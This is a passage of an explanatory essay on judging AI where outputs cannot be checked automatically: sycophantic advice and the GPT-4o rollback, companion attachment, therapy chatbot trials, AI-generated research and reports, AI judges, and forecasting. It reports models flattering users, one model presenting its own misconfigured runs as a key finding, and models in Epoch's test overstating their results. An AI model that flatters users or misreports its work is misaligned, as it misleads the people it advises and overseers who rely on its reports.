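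Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a broader category. A classifier labeled roughly 6% of about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 as asking what the user should do in their own life. Health and careers each accounted for about a quarter of these, and relationships for 12%, or about 0.7% of all conversations.

A small share of messages can still involve many people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 8% did so every week. Most used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, which weren't designed as companions.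 These figures don't measure the value of the conversations, but some users told Claude that they had come because they couldn't get or afford a professional, so their alternative may be no help at all.

### Why approval is a poor proxy for welfare

Personal advice can change the judgment of the person who rates it, whereas a programmer who reviews code is no worse at reviewing it afterwards.

Suppose a man promised to come to his sister's birthday dinner, went to a football match instead, and now asks a chatbot whether she is overreacting. The chatbot could reply that he has a right to his own time and that her anger comes from a need for control. Or it could point out that he had promised, that she may have felt humiliated in front of her guests, and that he could ring her tonight. The first reply is nicer to read, and it seems perceptive because it makes him surer that he was right. The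 second stings, and he will see the benefit only if he and his sister make up. His sister doesn't get to rate either reply, although she has the most to lose from the first.

Say that 70% of people in his position would give the flattering reply a thumbs-up and 60% would give one to the frank reply. A developer then trains a model on these ratings, using the same procedure as for verifiable rewards but with approval in place of the automatic check. If the model started out giving each reply half the time, the training goal is best met when

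$$\frac{P(\text{flattering})}{P(\text{frank})} = e^{(0.7-0.6)/\beta}$$

where β is again the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With β at 0.05, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, so the model flatters 88% of the time. A modest difference in approval has become a large difference in behaviour. If the sister forgave him after 60% of frank replies and only 30% of flattering ones, the result would be the same, because nothing in the formula depends on what she does.

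This is sycophancy, telling users what pleases them instead of what is true or good for them. It can happen without bad intentions, and the ratings are useful most of the time, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

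OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used its memory of past chats, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

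In the quarrel example, giving more weight to user ratings can make the flattering reply score higher than the frank one, even though the developer still rewards honesty. Suppose the frank reply gets 0.6 for user ratings and 0.8 for honesty, while the flattering reply gets 0.7 and 0.6. If the two scores count equally, the frank reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65. If user ratings count for three quarters of the total, the flattering reply wins by 0.675 to 0.65.

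The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests before launch and in an A/B test, where the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they weren't specifically checking for sycophancy. No launch test measured it either, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. The company gave more weight to the good test results than to a few testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

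The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the new training signal had rewarded those same thumbs ratings. An AI payroll checker has the same weakness if it misreads the same overtime rule as the AI it is checking.

OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy but no measurement of whether its models followed it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, the document setting out how OpenAI's models should behave, has a whole section against sycophancy.

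OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions by the Sunday after the launch and started a full rollback on Monday. This quick response suggests that people can detect this kind of failure, at least when it is as blatant as it was here. A model that took the user's side only slightly too often might have stayed in use much longer.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat personality and behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results were good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. These changes should catch flattery sooner, but they don't measure whether users are better off for asking.

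### Experiments on flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often models flatter people and how the flattery affects them. They first gave 11 models about 11,600 descriptions of personal situations. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than humans did. The descriptions included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong in all of these cases, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

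Three experiments then compared people who got a flattering reply with people who got a critical one. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the difference flattery made, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
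|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the style of the reply nor its label made a significant difference to these effects. People trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of participants who got critical replies apologised or admitted fault when writing to the other person in the quarrel, compared with 50% of those who got flattering ones.

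Participants also preferred the flattering version. In the live chat, they rated its answers about 9% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. So the birthday dinner example is realistic in assuming that flattery earns slightly better ratings.

The live experiment had no neutral chatbot, though, so its results can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. The instructions in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint required one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, whatever the user had done. Some participants presumably had nothing to apologise for, and for them the critical chatbot was the misleading one. The imagined quarrels are better evidence on this point, because outsiders had agreed who was in the wrong. All three experiments measured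 what people said straight after one exchange, and nobody checked whether participants later made up with the other person.

Developers can at least measure sycophancy, and so can reduce it. Anthropic's classifier found it in 9% of conversations in which users asked for guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. It was twice as common when the user had pushed back against Claude's first answer. Anthropic then trained Claude on practice conversations based on the ways people push back, with another copy of Claude grading the replies. In a stress test, the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor. Other things also changed between the two models, so the new training may not explain all of the improvement.

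Less flattery doesn't necessarily mean better advice. A model that told everyone to apologise would score well on a sycophancy test but give terrible advice to someone with a violent partner. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or what people did next.

### Loneliness and attachment

Researchers have to follow people for weeks to find out what happens next. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions of an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They created the versions by adjusting the model's internal activations, with behavior ranging from cold and formal to very friendly and relationship-seeking.

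In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. But people who had the relationship-seeking versions became more attached, reporting more distress at the end of their chats and more desire for AI companionship in future. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, and the relationship-seeking versions produced one extra case for every 23 people. Mental health and social life were no better with these versions than with the relationship-avoiding ones.

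Companies usually train models on ratings from single conversations, when users find a friendly manner most appealing. Kirk and colleagues conclude that these ratings systematically overestimate how much people will approve of that manner in the long run. Waiting three weeks to ask for ratings would remove some of the error, but ratings of how engaging a model is would still not measure users' growing attachment.

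Other trials have mostly found little benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who talked to a companion chatbot every day for three weeks were no less lonely afterward than people who played word games. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Talking to a chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal. Texting another student reduced it by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

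By contrast, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports experiments in which companions temporarily relieved loneliness, more than watching YouTube did and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The effect seemed to come from users feeling heard.

Evidence of harm is harder to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who spent longer on it ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after accounting for how they had started out. But participants chose how long to chat, and those having a bad month may have chatted more because of it. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed companion users at two points in time, also links sustained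 use to lower well-being and attributes the link to less contact with people. It has the same difficulty separating cause from effect.

### Therapy chatbots and symptom scales

Psychotherapy is also a conversation about feelings, and clinicians test it by measuring patients' symptoms before and after treatment. They can do this even though nobody can judge sentence by sentence whether a therapist is doing it well. On the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, patients rate how often in the past two weeks they have had each of nine problems, such as poor sleep or little interest in doing things. The ratings add up to a score between 0 and 27.

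The patient still answers the questions, but they are about the patient's life instead of the therapist, and they come some time after the conversation. A therapist therefore can't earn a good score just by being agreeable at the time.

Researchers have used these scales to evaluate chatbots for years. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies and finds consistent short-term falls in depression and mixed results for anxiety. In the first randomised trial, students who used the chatbot Woebot for two weeks finished about 0.44 standard deviations less depressed than students who only received information. This is a moderate effect, meaning the average Woebot user was less depressed than about 67% of the comparison group.

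Unlike Woebot, which mostly followed scripts, Therabot writes its own replies. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to either Therabot or a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depressed users' symptoms fell by 51% on average, and that users trusted Therabot about as much as they would a professional.

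Part of that 51% would probably have happened anyway, because people tend to sign up for treatment when they feel at their worst. The waiting-list comparison accounts for this, but not for the effect of regular attention, which any chatbot might provide. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) designed a pilot trial that better accounts for attention. One group uses a therapy chatbot, another uses ordinary ChatGPT, and a third only fills in questionnaires.

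Follow-up is usually short. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a two-week trial of a newer version of Woebot. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 users of another mental-health chatbot for ten weeks but had no comparison group.

### Whether the value lies in what nobody can check

People can judge some of the value of emotional support for themselves. If a widower enjoys chatting to an AI in the evening, his enjoyment is part of the chat's value, and he knows best how much he enjoys it. Relief from depression can be assessed with an accepted measure. Help with judging people and making decisions, such as whether to forgive a sister or leave a marriage, is harder to evaluate, because someone who stays married never sees how leaving would have turned out.

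As with the business assistant in Kenya, a trial can still measure what such advice does on average. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had a representative sample of 2,302 British people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, including more than 60% when the stakes were high. Yet their well-being was no better than the control group's.

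The advice may have done little good, or it may have had benefits that a well-being questionnaire after three weeks would miss, such as a better job next year. Either way, people acted on it much more readily than its measured benefits would justify. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons, so they aren't wholly uncritical, but a fluent model rarely gives obviously bad reasons.

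So far the best evidence of benefit comes from therapy, where good measures exist. This may only mean that researchers find benefits where they can measure them. Still, anyone who thinks the unmeasured uses are more valuable has to estimate that value with little help from the trials.

Developers may also be able to remove some of the danger without making the AI much less useful. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the relationship-seeking versions increased attachment, but people rated them no more helpful than the others. A company could therefore tone down the friendly manner. It might lose some users to a friendlier competitor, but that is a commercial problem more than an oversight problem.

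### Are follow-up measures enough?

Medicine has accepted talking therapies based on trials, without any way to verify each session. AI companies could run far larger trials than any clinic. To detect a tiny difference in well-being, 0.05 standard deviations, a company would need about 12,500 people split into two groups, or one in 40,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025. It could give each group a different version of a model and, after a month, ask how they were rather than whether they liked the last reply. This test would have a fair chance of detecting a model that users liked but that slightly lowered their well-being.

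At their present pace, companies can wait about a month at most for results. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and the five-month trial in Kenya risked outlasting the model it tested. Friendships and marriages often take years to fail, so a trial could end before such effects appear.

Only the user fills in the scales, so they also miss effects on other people. A man who has stopped speaking to his sister may feel relieved and score better, while she would score worse but isn't in the trial. A trial can also easily miss rare disasters. If long conversations with a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial of 2,000 people would have an 82% chance of including no such case, while 500 million users would include 50,000. Some harms of this kind have come to light through lawsuits, such as those Kirk and colleagues mention over the deaths of young users.

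The clinical standards seem adequate for a patient with a diagnosis who uses a chatbot for a set period, provided that trials get longer and use better comparison groups. They fit everyday advice less well, though more effort could close some of the gaps. Researchers could survey partners and relatives as well as users, and companies could check their records for rare harms after release, as drug regulators do.

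Damage to people's own judgment is the hardest to measure because there is no accepted scale for how well someone sees their own part in a quarrel. As a start, researchers could build on the letters in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. They could randomly assign people a frank or a flattering model for a year, then ask them to respond to a new quarrel without AI and have outsiders judge the responses. The outsiders would need to agree on who was in the wrong, which is much harder for a failing marriage than for a missed birthday dinner.

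## Research ideas and professional reports

Experts disagree when they judge research, just as people with no training disagree when they judge other couples' quarrels. Journals, funders and employers rely on these experts to decide which idea is worth pursuing, what a body of evidence shows and whether a report is good. Their judgments direct a lot of other work. A team that picks a bad idea can spend a year carrying it out well and still produce nothing useful.

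### Why experts disagree, and how polish misleads them

Two experts can agree on every fact about a proposal and still rate it differently. Suppose both experts give proposal A 8 out of 10 for novelty and 4 for soundness, and give proposal B 5 and 6. An expert who puts 70% of the weight on novelty and the rest on soundness prefers A, by 6.8 to 5.3. An expert who reverses those weights prefers B, by 5.7 to 5.2. No experiment could show that either is wrong, because they want different things from research.

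Experts also have to guess how the work will turn out. Doing the work can settle disagreements about this, but most proposals are never carried out. A funder that rejects an idea rarely finds out whether it would have succeeded, just as a firm that stays out of Brazil never learns how much it would have sold there.

A finished report can be much better written than it is reasoned. Good writing used to be some evidence of good work, because careful people tended to take care over both. Suppose half of all reports are sound, and that 80% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones are well written. A well-written report is then sound 73% of the time. If a language model makes every report well written, that figure falls to 50%, and the quality of the writing no longer helps readers tell which reports are sound.

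The remaining faults are also getting harder to spot. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 nearly matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. It still falls well behind people in places, but these weaknesses are harder to describe because they no longer come from simple errors or invented facts. A reviewer who finds that all of a report's citations are real may wrongly conclude that the report is sound.

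### Epoch's tests on its own work

Epoch AI tested how well models do professional work by giving them some of its own (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch graded the results by hand against a rubric of the criteria it would apply to an employee's work.

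Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that takes judgment. When Epoch asked for a graphic and supplied many examples of its style, Fable 5.1 made a chart with so much information that it was hard to read, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one.

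GPT-6 Astra made a worse mistake in a pilot experiment where it had to evaluate other models. It set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Anyone who opened a few of the failed runs would probably have noticed the problem, and repeating them with a higher limit would have confirmed it. The check was easy, but a reader who saw only the finding would have had little reason to make it, because it is quite plausible that models fail on a fifth of a set of problems.

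Hong and colleagues count a score of 65% as a failed task rather than a job two thirds done. Epoch would have rejected such work from an employee or sent it back for revision. Models may also have met mostly the easier criteria. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. A person still has to find out which third of the work is wrong, which can mean checking all of it.

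Average scores can also rise a long way before any piece of work is acceptable. If a report has to meet 20 criteria, and a model has the same independent chance *p* of meeting each, its chance of meeting them all is

$$p^{20}$$

The chance of meeting every criterion is about 1 in 5,500 when *p*, the chance of meeting each one, is 65%, and 1 in 53 when *p* is 82%. It climbs to 36% when *p* is 95% and 82% when *p* is 99%. In practice, a model that meets one criterion is more likely to meet the others, so the true chances are higher. But the calculation shows how AI could do whole tasks badly for years and then take them over within a few model generations.

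Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. So the models' failure on the remaining tasks is partly a result of how Epoch chose them.

In November, Epoch published results for six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models met the standard Epoch would expect of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

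Epoch is one organisation with its own house style, so other employers might be easier or harder to please. As in METR's study of project maintainers, the models also had no chance to revise their work in response to comments.

### What happened when researchers carried out AI ideas

Expert grades show whether experts approve of a piece of work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether experts still approved of research ideas after someone had carried them out.

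In an earlier study, experts scored ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Some ideas came from human researchers and others from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the experts preferred the AI ideas. For the new study, 43 researchers each received one of these ideas at random, without knowing its source. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea.

The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know whose ideas they were, read the papers and code and wrote 181 reviews. The table shows average scores out of 10 before and after the researchers did the work.

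| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost about two points overall, and the human ideas lost about 0.6. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more on all four measures. Random errors in the first scores are unlikely to explain the difference, because they should have affected both groups alike. The first reviewers seem to have overrated the AI ideas in particular.

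It is less clear that the human ideas turned out better. They finished ahead on every measure, but when Si and colleagues counted each idea once, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Most correlations between scores before and after the work were weak, so the first reviews were a poor guide to which ideas would succeed.

Some AI ideas were too ambitious for a small project. One was to have native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, which a reviewer praised as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out had an AI model rate the answers instead, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for this. Researchers made similar changes to six AI ideas, but leaving those six out didn't alter the conclusions.

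A bigger reason seems to be that reviewers of a proposal often assume the method will work. One wrote that the value of an AI idea was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing costs, which the proposal reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

Carrying out an idea was the more reliable check, but it cost about $2,700 in researchers' pay alone ($20 an hour plus a $600 bonus), compared with $50 for a review. Prompting is also one of the cheapest kinds of research to try, while testing an idea for a new drug would take years.

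### Newer models on a harder research problem

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so how its ideas fared is weak evidence about current models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch test in which newer models had to both come up with an idea and carry it out. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised AI chips to invent a better technique for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch compared their results with those of a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

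Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol made a small improvement, apparently by copying known methods, and achieved 15% of the human technique's gains once Epoch allowed for slower training. Both models also made their results look better than they were, so the researchers had to check every result.

Two newer models had probably been trained on the paper but still failed to match it. Even with a good idea available, they had trouble making it work. But Epoch's comparison was demanding, because it measured the models against a single published success, and most human attempts to invent a training technique presumably fail too.

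### AI models as judges

If AI models could judge research well, they could screen thousands of ideas and reports at little cost. So far they are unreliable at this. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites two studies from 2025. One found that the quality of AI judgments varied so much from task to task that people need to validate them against human judgments. The other found that, compared with expert reviews, AI reviews of research papers focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty.

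*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, from the US policy institute RAND, compared five ways of having a model grade a single piece of work, using four sets of work that experts had already graded. Giving the model one rubric consistently worked best, ahead of more elaborate methods such as splitting up the criteria. This may be because a report can do well on each criterion and still be poor as a whole. RAND also warns that existing AI judges are biased and depart from expert opinion, particularly in specialised scientific fields and where safety is at stake.

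*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) examines AI systems that do research from the first idea to the finished paper. It concludes that scores from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reviews papers, "cannot be trusted in isolation". Reviews that also considered the material behind each paper revealed three kinds of failure.

Hong found that AI models acting as judges in Epoch's November test also preferred their own output to better work by people. This bias may help explain why they relied on their first attempts instead of writing new drafts.

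An AI judge might also give higher marks for length, a confident tone or neat headings. Researchers can test for this fairly easily by padding a report with sentences that add nothing or rewriting it in a plainer style, then checking whether the score changes. It is harder to test whether a judge detects a deep flaw, such as the one in Astra's pilot experiment, because someone has to find the flaw first.

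Even an accurate judge can make poor recommendations when good work is rare. Suppose 10 of 100 reports are excellent, and a judge correctly classifies 90% of the excellent reports and 90% of the rest. It will recommend nine excellent reports and nine others, so half of its recommendations will be wrong.

Researchers usually measure AI judges by how often they agree with experts, which works badly when the experts are wrong. A model that agreed perfectly with the first reviewers in Si and colleagues' study would have rated the AI ideas higher and missed the weaknesses that the later reviewers found. A better standard would be how ideas turn out in practice, and Si and colleagues suggest training models to predict this from the results of past projects.

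### What better judgment would be worth

The essay *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* favours building AI that can make open-ended judgments, but doubts that better judgment is worth as much as advocates of such AI usually assume. It points out that conventional wisdom is often decent, and that many bad decisions result from conflicts of interest or stubbornness, which better advice wouldn't fix. Organisations also depend on many things besides strategy. One guess in the essay is that making a company's overall strategy 20% better might increase its profits by only 0.5%.

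The 0.5% figure is an illustration, and a gain of that size can still be a lot of money. A company that makes $10 billion a year would gain $50 million, enough to pay for a lot of checking. Research may also differ from business strategy. If one idea in a hundred produces most of a field's progress, someone who could recognise it in advance would save the cost of trying many of the others. Trying 100 prompting ideas at $2,700 each would cost $270,000, while trying only the best ten would cost $27,000. The saving would be far larger in fields where each trial costs millions.

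### Weak training signals or ordinary gaps

There are two common explanations for why AI does worse at this kind of work. One is that, as verifier's law implies, models learn little research judgment in training because developers can't score it automatically. The other is that these are ordinary gaps in ability, which will close as developers build larger and better models, as many earlier gaps did.

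If training causes the gaps, models should keep improving faster at work that can be checked automatically, and their judgment should improve mainly where developers find a new way to score it. If the gaps are ordinary, models should improve at both kinds of work together, perhaps with a delay, and models that are equally good in general should be about equally good at research.

Recent progress in freelance work favours the second explanation. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which covers real projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design and video. Human evaluators judge whether each AI result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The highest success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. But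 a client's instructions often specify much of what counts as success. One project, for example, was to make a digital copy of an existing engagement ring, which is easier to judge than a research idea.

Coding offers similar evidence. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* notes that models have also become better at parts of programming that are hard to verify, such as writing elegant code and clear documentation. But METR's comparison of maintainers' reviews with automatic tests suggests that models may have improved more slowly at these parts than at those that are easy to verify.

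Epoch's November results suggest that general ability alone does not determine performance. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores but finished 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. The two companies may have trained their models differently for such tasks. But a benchmark index mostly measures work that is easy to grade, so the models may also differ in general abilities that it misses.

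Epoch's test of inventing a training technique is some evidence against a simple version of the other view, because the models did badly even though success was measured by a number everyone could agree on. Developers could still have trouble training models on such problems, because one attempt can take up to 3,000 chip-hours and a thousand could take up to three million.

A better test would pair tasks that take people equally long and need similar expertise, but differ in whether a program can check them. For instance, it could compare finding an error in a statistical analysis with deciding which of two sound analyses answers a more useful question. Researchers could then track the difference in success rates over several generations of models. AI companies would also have to disclose which tasks they had trained on. Otherwise, outsiders couldn't tell whether judgment had improved because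 the models were larger or because a company had found a new way to score it.

The way models learn research judgment affects how dangerous their progress would be. If they need a good way to score judgment before they can learn it, developers will have to invent one, and people could use the same method to check the models' work. But if judgment improves with general ability alone, models could start making important research decisions before anyone can reliably tell good decisions from bad ones.

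## Forecasts and medical diagnoses, where the answer comes later

Nobody can check a forecast of a 70% chance of a recession next year when it is made, but anyone can score it once the year is over. The same delay applies to many medical diagnoses, whereas a funder that rejects a research idea doesn't find out what would have happened. Forecasts and diagnoses therefore help to show whether delay alone is enough to make oversight fail.

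In the 1980s, respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found this odd, because it left unclear what made them experts (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He went on to collect experts' forecasts and compare them with events. Other people can score a forecast if it gives a probability for a definite event by a fixed date, but an analyst can defend a vague warning of "instability" whatever happens.

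### The Brier score

The most common way to score a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast gets 0, and a forecast of 50% always gets 0.25.

Suppose Ana gives a bill an 80% chance of passing by June and Ben gives it 60%.

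| | Ana (80%) | Ben (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| The bill passes | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The bill fails | 0.64 | 0.36 |

If bills like this one pass 80% of the time, Ana will average 0.16 and Ben 0.20. But Ben will get the better score on one bill in five, so a single result is weak evidence of who is the better forecaster.

Neither of them can gain by exaggerating. If the true chance is *q*, a forecaster's average score is

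$$(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$$

The second term is luck, which no forecaster can remove. The first term is zero only when the forecast equals the true chance, so forecasters do best by reporting exactly what they believe. A consultant may win over a client by sounding more certain than the evidence allows, but overstating certainty would worsen a forecaster's expected score.

### How many questions it takes to tell two forecasters apart

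Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.02 on average, and the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. After *n* independent questions, the standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves the average, is 0.2/√*n*. For the difference to be two standard errors,

$$0.02 = 2 \times \frac{0.2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

so √*n* is 20 and *n* is 400. A difference of 0.02 is realistic. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 in October 2025 and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, scored 0.081.

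Even with 400 questions, the chance of seeing a lead that large is only about 50%, because luck is as likely to shrink the measured lead as to enlarge it. Raising the chance to 80% takes about 785 questions. If the true difference is half as big, these question counts are four times as large.

Forecasting platforms can supply that many questions. Metaculus (2026) planned 300 to 500 for its summer tournament for AI systems. It also runs a series of two-week contests with about 60 questions each, and software writes and resolves the questions. At that rate, 400 questions take 14 weeks, so people can learn how good a model is while they are still using it. By contrast, a firm that enters a new country every few years will never see 400 results.

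### AI against professional forecasters

AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time an AI had won it (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). The Cup is open to people and machines, and entrants answer new topical questions each week for about four months. De Neufville argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). De Neufville has been working with a company that builds AI forecasters.

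Luck can decide who comes first among hundreds of contestants, so Metaculus's comparison of two teams is better evidence. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals and compares them with the combined forecasts of the ten best AI systems, which it picks on other questions. On a yes-or-no question where the answer turns out to be yes, the AI team scores

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{AI}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}\right)$$

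In spring 2025 the AI team averaged −20.03, meaning it typically assigned the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 on questions from May to August 2026, or about 99.7% as much probability. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the 2026 one about 94% of the time.

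This doesn't prove that the teams are equal. In spring 2026, the professionals led by 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the AI team. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* warns against calling such a result a tie. Individual professionals also did better than the team scores suggest, and in the summer four of the ten beat every individual AI system.

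The spring questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, what petrol would cost in the United States in April, and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by 15 March. The tournament opened in January and all its questions resolved by the end of May, many within weeks. The summer tournament followed a similar schedule.

Another set of results comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably matched superforecasters there too. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters see the market price, which is roughly the crowd's probability. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested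 had demonstrably beaten that price, and neither had the median superforecaster. A model can therefore score well on these questions by repeating the price, so a good score isn't evidence of its own judgment. The institute could deal with this by scoring only improvements on the price, or by asking about events that nobody bets on.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity and reports that language models haven't matched superforecasters in its work for clients, though the sample is small. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. But it is right that Metaculus asks only short-term questions.

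For short-term questions, then, delay is more of an inconvenience than a barrier. While waiting to see whether a forecast was right, a buyer can check the system's past record. AI forecasting is also valuable. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, whereas an AI system can answer almost any question on request.

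### Diagnosing simulated patients

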